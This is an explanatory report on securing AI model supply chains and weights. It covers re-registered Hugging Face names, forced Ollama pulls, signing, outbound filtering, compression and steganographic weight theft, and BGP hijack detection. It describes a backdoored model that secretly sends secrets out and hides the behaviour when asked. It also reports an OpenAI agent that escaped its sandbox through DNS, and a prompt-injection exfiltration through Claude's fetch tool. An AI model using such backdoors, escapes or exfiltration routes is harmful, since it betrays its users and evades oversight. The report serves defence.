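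Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to them. When the service deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, while on Azure they obtained the endpoint's permissions, a possible way into the rest of a customer's account. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to names anyone could claim, but they mention no case of a criminal claiming one.

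They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose owners' accounts no longer exist. This closes most of the gap, but a name that someone abandons and someone else registers between two scans might still get through, because the account would exist again by the next scan.

Apps hosted on Hugging Face have a related weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) explains that the site forms an app's web address by replacing the slash in its name with a hyphen, so two accounts can produce the same address. Once an app's owner deletes it, another account can claim the address, and websites that embed the old app will display the new one.

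An impostor can also use a company name that nobody has registered on a model-sharing site. Prompt Risk DB reproduces a case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which a researcher registered an unverified organisation on Hugging Face under a real company's name. Employees found it, assumed it was official and joined. If employees could be fooled, outsiders looking for the company's models could easily be fooled too.

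### Servers that fetch a model for anyone who asks

An attacker may be able to choose which model an Ollama server downloads and which registry it comes from. Ollama uses its official registry by default, but Wiz's *Probllama* notes that it can also use private registries, which anyone can set up. The command to download a model, called a pull, arrives over the same connection as ordinary queries, and Ollama has no built-in password. It normally accepts connections only from its own machine, but Zenity Labs finds that operators often open it to the internet by mistake.

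In 2024, Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* reported as a vulnerability that a stranger could make an Ollama server download a model from an unverified source. Ollama's maintainers disputed the report and recommended that operators filter which functions outsiders can reach. Oligo's criticism of the default is fair, since operators who don't know about the risk won't add a filter, although downloading from a private registry is a legitimate feature. Oligo suggested moving the administrative functions to a separate port, as two similar programs already do, so that operators could accept outside queries without also accepting download requests.

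GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, the senders put addresses of their choosing into pull commands, which normally download models, to make the servers connect to those addresses. The campaign came from 62 internet addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because the addresses in the commands belonged to a service that testers use to confirm that a server has made a connection.

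The total of 91,403 sessions greatly overstates the interest in pulls, because in 80,469 of them (88%) two machines were checking which models were available, probably to find relays that would give them free access to commercial models.

A forced pull can do harm even if nobody uses the downloaded model. OSV's *CVE-2026-85180*, published on 3 September 2026, describes a flaw in Ollama versions 0.30.0 to 0.33.2. A malicious registry could redirect the download to another address, including one inside the victim's network. Ollama didn't check the new destination, so an outsider could use the Ollama server to reach machines they couldn't contact directly.

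### What the OllamaDrama decoys recorded

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoy servers from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. The decoys imitated Ollama but ran no model. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, and almost four in five requests were only for information about the server or its models.

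Pull commands made up 3,832 of the requests and came from just 45 addresses.

| What the pull command asked for | Requests |
|---|---|
| A made-up name, apparently to test whether the server would obey | 2,232 |
| An ordinary public model | 729 |
| A model altered so that it no longer refuses requests | 501 |
| A model hosted in the cloud | 282 |
| A file path on the server | 55 |
| An outside web address | 17 |
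| An address inside the server's own network | 10 |
| Other or empty | 6 |

Most of the outside addresses followed the pattern of the testing service that GreyNoise had seen. Three did not, and Elzer and colleagues classify them as attempts to make the server download unknown models. Even these may have been tests, because the requested names contained the number 85180, which matches the flaw published in September. The decoys therefore give good evidence that people are checking whether pulls work, but very little evidence that anyone is distributing harmful weights this way.

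Model spoofing, in which someone creates a model on the server under an official model's name, was also rare. The decoys received 121 requests to create a model, 29 of which reused official names. Elzer and colleagues suggest that people do this to test whether the server allows it or to deceive the server's users. Some creation requests included new standing instructions for the model, and in 27 requests these contained a message claiming that the senders had broken into the system and asking for a bitcoin donation.

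A spoofed model of this kind can use genuine weights, because the attacker has changed only the name and the instructions, so an operator who checks only the weights file would find nothing wrong. Spoofing could also make a forced pull more dangerous. A model pulled from another registry normally keeps that registry's address in its name, so users won't select it by accident unless someone gives it a familiar name.

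Decoys can't show how often such requests succeed on real servers, but there are many potential targets. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, according to Elzer and colleagues. Oligo had counted about 10,000 two years earlier.

### Safe to load, harmful to run

A replacement file saved in Pickle, an older format for models, can contain program code that attacks a server as soon as the file is loaded. Criminals use this method, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports finding malware in models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the machine. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report.

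A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers, so loading the file can't run hidden code. The format has few drawbacks for users, but it doesn't protect them from ordinary program code that a repository may contain alongside the weights.

The format also doesn't affect what the model does once it is running. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an open-weight model with eight billion parameters to check for command-line access at the start of a conversation. If it detected access, it issued a command that sent a secret from its environment to an outside server, then answered the user normally. Without access it behaved like any other model, so a tester using only a chat window would have seen nothing unusual.

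The training took about three hours on a single Apple chip of the kind used in laptops. The model did this in all 20 trials in which its instructions told it not to. In ten further trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the behaviour, and its answers never revealed it. These are laboratory results with one small model, and the theft works only if the agent program runs commands without asking for approval and can access a secret, both of which are common among coding agents.

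Haryati and Zychlinski argue that no file scanner can find such behaviour, because it looks like any other ability of the model until the right situation arises. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since they cite an earlier experiment, SilentCall, that exposed a similar model by examining the statistical distribution of its weights. But nobody has shown that this works on models whose makers expect this check. For now, a company depends mostly on knowing who trained the model and whether the file is still the one they published.

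### Checksums and pinned versions

Suppose a publisher's website offers a weights file, A, and its SHA-256 checksum, a 256-bit hash of the file. A company downloads both during a route hijack that sends its requests to the attacker's server. The attacker returns a different file, B, with B's checksum. The company computes the checksum of the file it received, finds that it matches, and loads B, although the match shows only that B arrived undamaged.

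Now suppose the company had recorded A's checksum a month earlier. B doesn't match it, so the company rejects the file. To pass this check, the attacker would need a different file with the same checksum as A, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Getting the checksum from a second server also helps, unless the attacker has diverted traffic to that server too. The false certificate in the Virtualizor case covered many of the supplier's domain names, so another page on the same supplier's website is a poor second source.

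Hugging Face identifies each version of a repository by a commit hash, a fingerprint that depends on the files in it. A program can request a particular version by its hash, a practice that Saraf and Balassiano call pinning and recommend. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* says the program must give the full hash, not the usual seven-character abbreviation. A label such as "v1.0" is not a substitute for the hash, because a new owner of the account can attach the same label to other files.

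Pinning the full hash works well against a re-registered name. The download fails unless the new owner has copied the original history, in which case the user gets the original files.

Pinning is less reliable against a hijacked server. The hash specifies which version to send, but an impostor server can ignore it, so the program has to recompute the checksums of the files it receives. It isn't clear that common programs do this. In a forum thread, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a user who had read the loading code asked whether the hash fixes the download or is used only to search the local cache. An operator worried about hijacks should compute the files' SHA-256 checksums separately and compare them with recorded ones.

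Saraf and Balassiano also advise companies to scan a model, copy it to their own storage and load it only from there, so that daily operation doesn't depend on the outside registry. The copy needs checking too, ideally whenever a server loads it, because someone inside the company's network could replace it. The check is quick even for a large model, since computing the checksum of a 131-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes.

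### Signed models

A company that relies on recorded checksums has to get a new one for each version. A signature avoids this, because the company needs to learn the publisher's identity only once.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for such signatures. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body. The procedure has three steps:

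1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration files as well as the weights.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list with a private key. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The recipient recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is the one they expected.

A signature protects the download only if the recipient checks who signed it, because an attacker can sign a replacement file with their own key. IBM's instructions for its Granite models include this check. The recipient specifies one IBM identity and the login service that authenticates it, and verification fails if anyone else signed the file.

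NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking that signature from NVIDIA's own catalogue. An attacker who had hijacked the catalogue and obtained a TLS certificate for it could replace all three. A user who had saved NVIDIA's certificate earlier would be safe. NVIDIA does recommend checking the fingerprint of the verification program, which is also downloaded.

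A valid signature from the right publisher may not prove which model has arrived. If a publisher signs all its models with one identity, an attacker could substitute a smaller model or an older version with known faults, and the signature would still be valid. The recipient should therefore also check the version, or pin the hash after verifying the signature.

| How the file was changed | Checksum from the same server | Checksum recorded earlier | Signature from a known identity |
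|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked server or dishonest mirror | No protection | Detects it | Detects it |
| Account name registered by someone else | No protection | Detects it | Detects it, if the identity isn't just the account name |
| Look-alike account | No protection | No protection if the checksum came from the look-alike | Detects it |
| Thief uploads a file through the publisher's account | No protection | Detects it | Detects it, if the signing key is kept elsewhere |
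| Stranger orders an Ollama server to pull a model | No protection | Only if the server enforces the check | Only if the server enforces the check |
| Publisher trained in the harmful behaviour | No protection | No protection | No protection, but the signer is known |

### Transparency logs

Publishers who don't want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the model. Sigstore records the signing in a transparency log, which is a public, append-only list. If a thief signs a model in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the entry in the log.

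A log doesn't stop the thief, and it helps only if somebody reads it. Josefsson (2026), writing on a mailing list about open-source security, doesn't think Sigstore's dependence on a central log is a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch it. He is more critical of how users are supposed to find the right public key. He thinks PGP, the older system, has never solved this well, and that its newer competitors have given up trying. Sigstore replaces the key with an identity such as an email address, which is easier to read, but the user still has to know which address belongs to the publisher's model team.

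### How far registries and publishers use signing

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more ambitious prototype at Google's model hub, Kaggle. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploading account, and records every signature in Sigstore's log. Kaggle then displays the model as "signed".

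Automatic signing is probably the only way to get most publishers' models signed, because it requires no effort from them. But it ties the signature to the hub account, so a thief who takes over the account can produce valid signatures. Someone who re-registers an old account name could do the same if the hub didn't distinguish the new owner from the old one. An impostor's web page can also display a false "signed" label as easily as a false checksum, so users have to run the verification themselves to benefit from signing.

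The signing tools are also still at an early stage. IBM calls its model signing experimental, and its instructions use Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which is labelled "alpha". Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for June doesn't mention signing, but it includes a change that lets publishers upload models from automated build systems without storing a secret token there, which leaves thieves one less credential to steal.

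A company will often find no signature to check on a model from Hugging Face, so the practical choice is to use a full version hash with recorded checksums. Operators of Ollama servers have a more urgent task, because an engineer's manual checks don't cover a model that a stranger orders the server to fetch. They need to put a login in front of the server and, as GreyNoise recommends, limit pulls to registries they trust.

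## Can filtering outbound traffic stop queries and weights from leaving?

Outbound filtering limits where a machine may send data and how much. For example, a rule can let an Ollama server download only from trusted registries. A company that uses AI models can also let its machines reach only approved endpoints, so that a changed setting doesn't send queries to an unauthorised server. A developer can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold its weights, so that stealing them takes months instead of hours.

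### Enforcing a list of approved endpoints

The filter usually runs on a firewall between the company's network and the internet, and it blocks every outgoing connection that isn't on a list of allowed connections.

The simplest list contains IP addresses, which works if the provider publishes a block of addresses it doesn't share, as Anthropic does. Many services share addresses with thousands of unrelated websites at a large hosting company, so a rule that permits the model's endpoint also permits an attacker's site at the same host. Addresses also change, and an outdated list blocks the real endpoint.

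A list of domain names avoids both problems. The company's DNS resolver can refuse to look up any other name, or the firewall can read the server name that most clients send unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. But a program that already knows an address can skip the lookup, and a malicious program can send an approved name while connecting to a different server. It helps if the firewall permits only addresses that the resolver has just returned for an approved name, but with shared hosting, an unapproved site can have the same address as an approved one.

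A filter can also compare domain names incorrectly. Claude Code could fetch pages from a list of trusted domains, such as modelcontextprotocol.io, without asking the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), it checked only the start of each name, so modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com passed, although that name belongs to whoever owns example.com. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw. The check was inside the agent, but a firewall rule can contain the same mistake. The end of a domain name determines who owns it, so a rule has to compare the end, including the dot before the trusted domain. Without the dot, a rule for example.com also admits badexample.com.

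An inspecting proxy can read the whole request because it ends the employee's TLS connection and opens another to the destination. It can check which API key the request carries, for example. This matters because a malicious program can send company files to an approved provider under the attacker's own account, where both the address and the name are correct. But the proxy holds every query and key in plain text, which makes it a valuable target. Clients with pinned certificates also stop working, and the proxy, rather than each client, has to check the provider's certificate.

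| Where the query would go | Address list | Name list | Inspecting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's server, after someone changes the endpoint setting | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A stranger's site on a shared address | Permitted | Blocked, unless the client gives a false name | Blocked |
| The approved provider, under a stranger's account | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked if the proxy checks keys |
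| An impostor on a hijacked route, with a valid certificate | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| An approved relay that forwards queries to another company | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

In the August case, which is the hijack in the table, even the strictest allowlist would still have let a Virtualizor customer's update program reach the attacker, because the name, address and certificate were all correct. The firewall checks a packet before it leaves, and the hijack diverts it afterwards.

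A list of approved endpoints is probably a company's best protection against changed settings and fake copies of an agent, because it works even if the attacker controls the program that sends the query. It covers a laptop outside the office only if the laptop's traffic passes through the company's network.

### Data that leaves through a permitted channel

Companies that block all other outbound traffic often still allow DNS lookups, because little works without them. Haryati and Zychlinski ran their altered model in a container whose gateway dropped every packet except DNS lookups. The secret still got out, encoded in the names that the model's command looked up. The ordinary resolver forwarded each lookup to a DNS server the attacker controlled, so the container never contacted the attacker directly.

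They list three cases from the past year in which the same channel worked on commercial systems. Researchers at Check Point used it to get data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. A team at Unit 42 used it to send data in both directions from an Amazon service that was supposed to have no external network access. The third case involved no attacker. During training, an OpenAI research agent that nobody had trained to do harm tested the limits of its sandbox, found that lookups still worked, and used them to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused tool-use training, evaluation and inference for its most capable models until it had dealt with the problem.

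A DNS resolver that answers only for approved names closes this channel. In Haryati and Zychlinski's test, it stopped the theft, and the refused lookups left a record of the attempt. However, the list of approved names has to be maintained because a coding agent needs package libraries, documentation and code hosts, and data could leave through each name added.

Permitted tools can also carry data out. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude's web-fetching tool in which a page offered links arranged by letter. By following these links, the model spelled out its user's name, home city and employer to the page's owner. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links inside pages it has fetched. When a provider's servers do the fetching, only a connection to an approved endpoint passes through the customer's firewall.

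Sometimes there is no working filter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test got into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Operators can easily test a filter before relying on it by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the network.

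Attackers can easily steal a password through DNS, but the channel is very poorly suited to stealing a model. Each lookup can carry at most about 150 bytes, which is enough for many API keys, but a weights file of one terabyte (TB) would take roughly seven billion lookups.

### How long a copy of the weights takes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 TB, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and about 93 days at one megabit per second (Mbit/s).

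A thief can compress the weights before sending them out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently, whereas a thief can repair the damage afterwards with extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model compressed to the same size with a leading conventional method scored no better than guessing.

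| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB file | Same model at 1.15 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 days |

The right-hand column assumes that a trillion-parameter model tolerates compression as well as a tiny one. Brown and colleagues expect larger models to do better, because their compressed weights stay closer to the originals. But when they compressed a seven-billion-parameter model to 1.52 bits, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. They had given it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. They suggest that hundredfold compression might be possible, but they base this on how close the compressed weights are to the originals and didn't test what the model can still do. A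 developer should plan for a sevenfold reduction from one byte per parameter and treat the larger figures as a possibility.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines. If 10,000 servers hold the same weights and each may send 1 Mbit/s, a thief who controls them all can take a different piece from each and copy the full set in 13 minutes.

### The cap can't fall below the answers

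A developer that sells access to its model has to let the answers out. Brown and colleagues estimate the volume of these answers for a service like ChatGPT. If each user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, and a word takes six characters of eight bits, that is 10 × 500 × 6 × 8 = 240,000 bits per user. For 100 million users, it comes to 3 TB a day, an average of 278 Mbit/s. A cap set at that average would let a 1 TB file through in eight hours. In practice the cap has to be higher, because people don't spread their questions evenly over the day.

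Sending each user one image a day multiplies total outbound traffic by about 51, to 14 Gbit/s, a rate at which the weights file could be sent out in less than ten minutes. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

In 2024, the AI safety group Redwood Research was more hopeful in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. It argued that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters, because a company that expected far more use would have spent more on training a better model. The total outflow would then be comparable to the size of the weights, and a thief would need a large share of it. On Brown and colleagues' figures, however, a popular service sends that much data in a day or so. Redwood's argument fits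 a very expensive model with few users better than a mass-market one. Redwood also gave only a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically.

Much of its proposal is about shrinking the answers. An inner data centre holds the weights, and an outer one deals with customers. Both hold a weaker model whose loss the developer could accept. The inner centre uses the weak model's predictions to compress each answer, and the outer one uses the same predictions to restore it. Words that the weak model would have guessed add almost no data to the transmission. Prompts, rejected drafts and most of the model's reasoning never need to leave the inner centre.

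Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked for a shorter version of each answer and then compressed it, which reduced it to about 3% of its original size. At that ratio, the 278 Mbit/s above would fall to 8.3 Mbit/s, and copying 1 TB would take 11 days.

In the more dramatic result, the weak model asks the strong one ten yes-or-no questions and then corrects its own answer, so only ten bits cross the boundary. Depending on the test, this fixed between 7% and 72% of the problems that the weak model first got wrong and a stronger one got right. But when the weak model answered its own questions, it still fixed between 6.5% and 67%. On most of the tests, then, most of the gain came from letting the weak model think again rather than from the ten bits. Shorter rewritten answers look like the more useful method for now, if customers accept them.

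### Weights hidden inside ordinary answers

A thief who floods a capped connection with weights will crowd out the real answers, and somebody will notice. It is quieter to hide the weights in the answers through small choices of wording, a technique called steganography. Brown and colleagues estimate the time in days as

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, 200,000 accounts, and a share of one tenth. The table also uses their assumption that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day.

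| What users receive | Time, full file | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Time, compressed to 1/32 | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |

The daily chance of detection is the least certain number here. If it is 1%, the thief's chance of success in the compressed text case falls from 83% to 15%. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size also leaves half a bit per parameter, and the small test model lost eight points of accuracy at about that level.

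Compressing the answers hinders a thief who hides weights in them less than one who sends weights openly, because it removes the predictable part of the text, which couldn't have carried hidden data. If a tenth of the uncompressed text could carry hidden data and compression shrinks the text to 3% of its original size, that capacity falls by about 70%, while total traffic falls by 97%.

The developer can instead check that its model wrote the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check, based on the idea behind Token-DiFR, in which a separate server repeats the model's random choices from the same starting value. If an answer contains a token that the model was unlikely to pick this way, someone may have chosen it to carry data. Small rounding differences between machines also cause some mismatches, so the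 method estimates how likely each mismatch is.

For a model with 30 billion parameters, this check left a thief less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide stolen data in. If the servers send 1 TB of answers a day, copying a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. A thief who first compressed that model to 1.15 bits per parameter would still need about 29 days. The check takes less computation than generating the answers, because a model reads existing text several times faster than it writes new text. But it works only if the thief doesn't control the checking server, and it limits only thieves who want to stay unnoticed. A thief who accepts being caught can send data at full speed until somebody cuts the connection.

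Brown and colleagues tried to protect the weights themselves, with modest results. Training a model to resist compression raised the thief's cost by 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together, was partly reversible. The researchers recovered a useful layer quickly, though a whole model was much harder. They prefer a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. The mark takes a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but it helps only after the theft, and they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it.

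### What developers say they do

In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits on outgoing bandwidth as preliminary and, unlike most of its more than 100 new controls, somewhat experimental. To set them up, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which already helped it detect attacks. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough that stealing a model unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone with deep access to its systems.

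By February 2026, an Anthropic risk report no longer called the limits preliminary and listed them first among ten notable controls on weights. Anthropic claimed only that the limits make stealing a multi-terabyte model slower and easier to detect. It did not state the cap, so outsiders can't tell which row of the copying-time table applies.

Several other controls restrict access to the stored file. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second employee's approval. According to the 2025 account, the employee must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Another rule rejects requests from outside approved network locations, so a thief can't use a stolen credential from their own computer. This rule is a cheap and effective complement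 to outbound filtering because it makes the thief work from inside, where the bandwidth limit applies.

Anthropic's stated aim does not cover attackers whom a state has directed at the company, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights. Later in 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei delayed training the next model from November to January, "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights and improve alignment, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The number of issues is a good argument for a cap on outbound traffic, which still works when a thief has found a flaw the company missed.

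### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

Most of these plans go back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The RAND report defines five security levels. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

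*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for level 5, written after consulting security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. It is meant to protect against an attacker with a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines, each in a single building. Hardware caps the outgoing flow, so the limit holds even if an intruder controls all the software and nobody notices. Anything too large for the cap leaves on encrypted drives.

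Thiergart and colleagues say the model must be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and that otherwise a developer needs different controls. They can meet this condition because the whole network has no connection to the internet. The standard is for a developer whose most valuable model does research inside the company, and it does not settle how to protect a model that answers the public.

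RAND's successor report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the methods behind a model rather than its weights. A person may be able to pass on these methods in a short conversation, which a bandwidth cap can't stop. A cap on the weights therefore offers less protection the more a rival can do with the methods alone.

### Keys that only approved machines receive

Encryption can make a stolen file worthless if the thief doesn't also get the key. A developer can tie the key to attestation:

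1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the key in a separate key service.
2. A server loads the approved software into an enclave and sends the key service an attestation.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the software's measurement with a list of approved versions.
4. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that enclave can read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

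If the weights are encrypted, someone who copies the storage or hijacks a route between two data centres gets only the encrypted file. That file can also move between sites at full speed, so the bandwidth cap needs to cover only machines that hold decrypted weights. Encryption protects weights in transit better than any defence that depends on the route.

The key service becomes attackers' target, because anyone who can add a version to its approved list can have the key sent to their own software. Changes to the list should therefore need two people's approval. The weights also have to be readable somewhere while the model runs, and a flaw like the one at NEAR AI would let an intruder into an enclave even if its attestation was valid.

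Current chips add another weakness. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, memory protection depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, and that commercial designs don't claim to withstand physical attack. The researchers want AI chips that decrypt the weights themselves and block access from the rest of the machine. These features take years to build, so AI developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

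### Insiders, research and misuse without copying

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop somebody who carries the weights out on a drive. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this is a serious gap, because Claude's weights run in ordinary Google, Amazon and Microsoft data centres, and Anthropic probably can't verify who touches the machines there. According to Anthropic's 2025 account, the company requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protection against insiders. These controls are reasonable protection against a dishonest technician, but weak if the partner's senior management is involved, since the partner would be producing the logs. Attested hardware reduces the need to trust the partner, though physical attacks limit the protection it offers.

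A cap on outbound traffic doesn't apply to copies of the weights kept outside the perimeter. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer.

The restrictions also slow down research. Work that reads the weights directly, such as fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings, has to happen inside the enclave, where the draft standard allows only tested and signed code to run. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange updates on drives, perhaps once a day. Redwood proposes putting researchers' computers beside the model and limiting what leaves the whole site, which would help with most daily work but not with distributed training. The more likely outcome is a growing list of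 exceptions, any one of which could be enough for a thief. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

An attacker may not need to copy the weights. Redwood concedes that someone who breaks into the servers could run the model there without supervision. In 2026, contractors did something similar without breaking into the servers that held the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. They took no weights, and a bandwidth cap would have let the answers they received through as ordinary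 traffic.

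## How is a diversion detected, and how soon?

During a hijack, the sender's own filters and logs look normal. The earliest evidence is usually public, because many networks share their routing tables and anyone can search them for announcements that shouldn't be there.

### What a route alert looks for

A route collector is a computer that receives BGP announcements from many networks and records them without carrying any traffic. The two main public collections are RIPE's, which Softaculous used for its measurements, and the University of Oregon's Route Views. In August, a RIPE collector recorded the false route for 162.55.80.0/24 at 20:57:30 UTC and Route Views recorded it at 21:01:04, according to Ipregistry. Within minutes, 584 of the networks that supply these collections had the false route.

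An alert program compares new announcements with the usual ones and looks for three kinds of change.

| Change | In the Virtualizor hijack | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new, smaller block | Yes, a /24 inside Hetzner's /16 | The holder has split its block to steer traffic |
| A new origin | No, the path ended in Hetzner's own number | The holder has moved the block to another network |
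| A new upstream network next to the origin | Yes, NexonHost | The holder has a new provider or peer |

Madory accepts that the correct origin could have made the new /24 look legitimate, but argues that the upstream should have drawn attention. If NexonHost had been an ordinary peer of Hetzner's, only a few networks would have reached Hetzner through it. In Softaculous's readings, every network that had a route to the /24 reached it through NexonHost until Hetzner intervened. A large host is very unlikely to choose a little-known one as the only way to reach some of its addresses.

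Hetzner could have used a simpler rule, because it knew which blocks it was announcing and the /24 wasn't one of them. Everywan recommends an alert for any smaller block that the holder didn't announce, and points out that RIPE's data is free. A tenant such as Softaculous can watch the same data but has to ask its host whether a new announcement is genuine.

### Twelve hours to the first correction

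Nobody seems to have acted on these records during the first night. Softaculous was the first party known to raise the alarm, and Hetzner made its correction almost twelve hours after the false route appeared. Virtualizor's incident report doesn't explain when or how the company noticed. The first check in its timeline was at about 08:00, when a server on the diverted route answered for Softaculous's domains with the false certificate.

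Softaculous says Hetzner never warned it and acknowledged the incident only on 31 August. Private DevOps rightly cautions that this is Softaculous's account of Hetzner's conduct, and that Hetzner has published nothing. Hetzner may have noticed the incident earlier without telling anyone.

In the July 2025 hijack, too, the first report came from a user who could not send emails, according to APNIC. Those announcements lasted 20 minutes at most, so a response as slow as the one in August would have come long after they ended.

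Hetzner's correction drew traffic away from the false route but did not remove its source. NexonHost could still send routes to Zet.net, and Hetzner's ROA still permitted a /24. When Hetzner withdrew its own /24 that afternoon, no network returned to the false route, so the attacker had evidently stopped announcing it by then. Ipregistry presumes that Hetzner took this to mean the attack was over. The false route returned less than six hours later with the same path.

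Hetzner kept its second correction, a /24, in place for longer. RIPE's records last show it on 2 September, the day the maximum length in Hetzner's ROA changed to 16. The company probably kept announcing the /24 until the stricter ROA took effect.

### Detectors, and how attackers mislead them

Radar, a public service from Cloudflare, gives each suspected hijack a confidence score. A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 7 medium, and 8 or more high. Suspicious evidence adds points and innocent signs subtract them, so an event with nine points of suspicious evidence and three points subtracted for an innocent sign would score six. Cloudflare's instructions show how to build an alert program that checks for new events every five minutes. That would have been quick enough in August, but one of the November hijacks of Bitcoin miners lasted only six minutes.

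Radar may also miss a hijack like the one in August. Its hijack reports cover changes of origin, but the forged route kept Hetzner as the origin. Its leak reports focus on routes that a network passes from one provider to another, whereas this route looked as if NexonHost were passing a peer's route to a provider.

Researchers have built detectors for such cases, including DFOH and BEAM. DFOH looks for new links between networks, meaning those absent from roughly 300 days of records, then uses details such as the networks' locations to assess whether each link is plausible. Hetzner and NexonHost exchange traffic directly, so DFOH might not have treated their link as new. BEAM measures how much the networks in a new path differ in role from those in the old one, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold based on recent changes.

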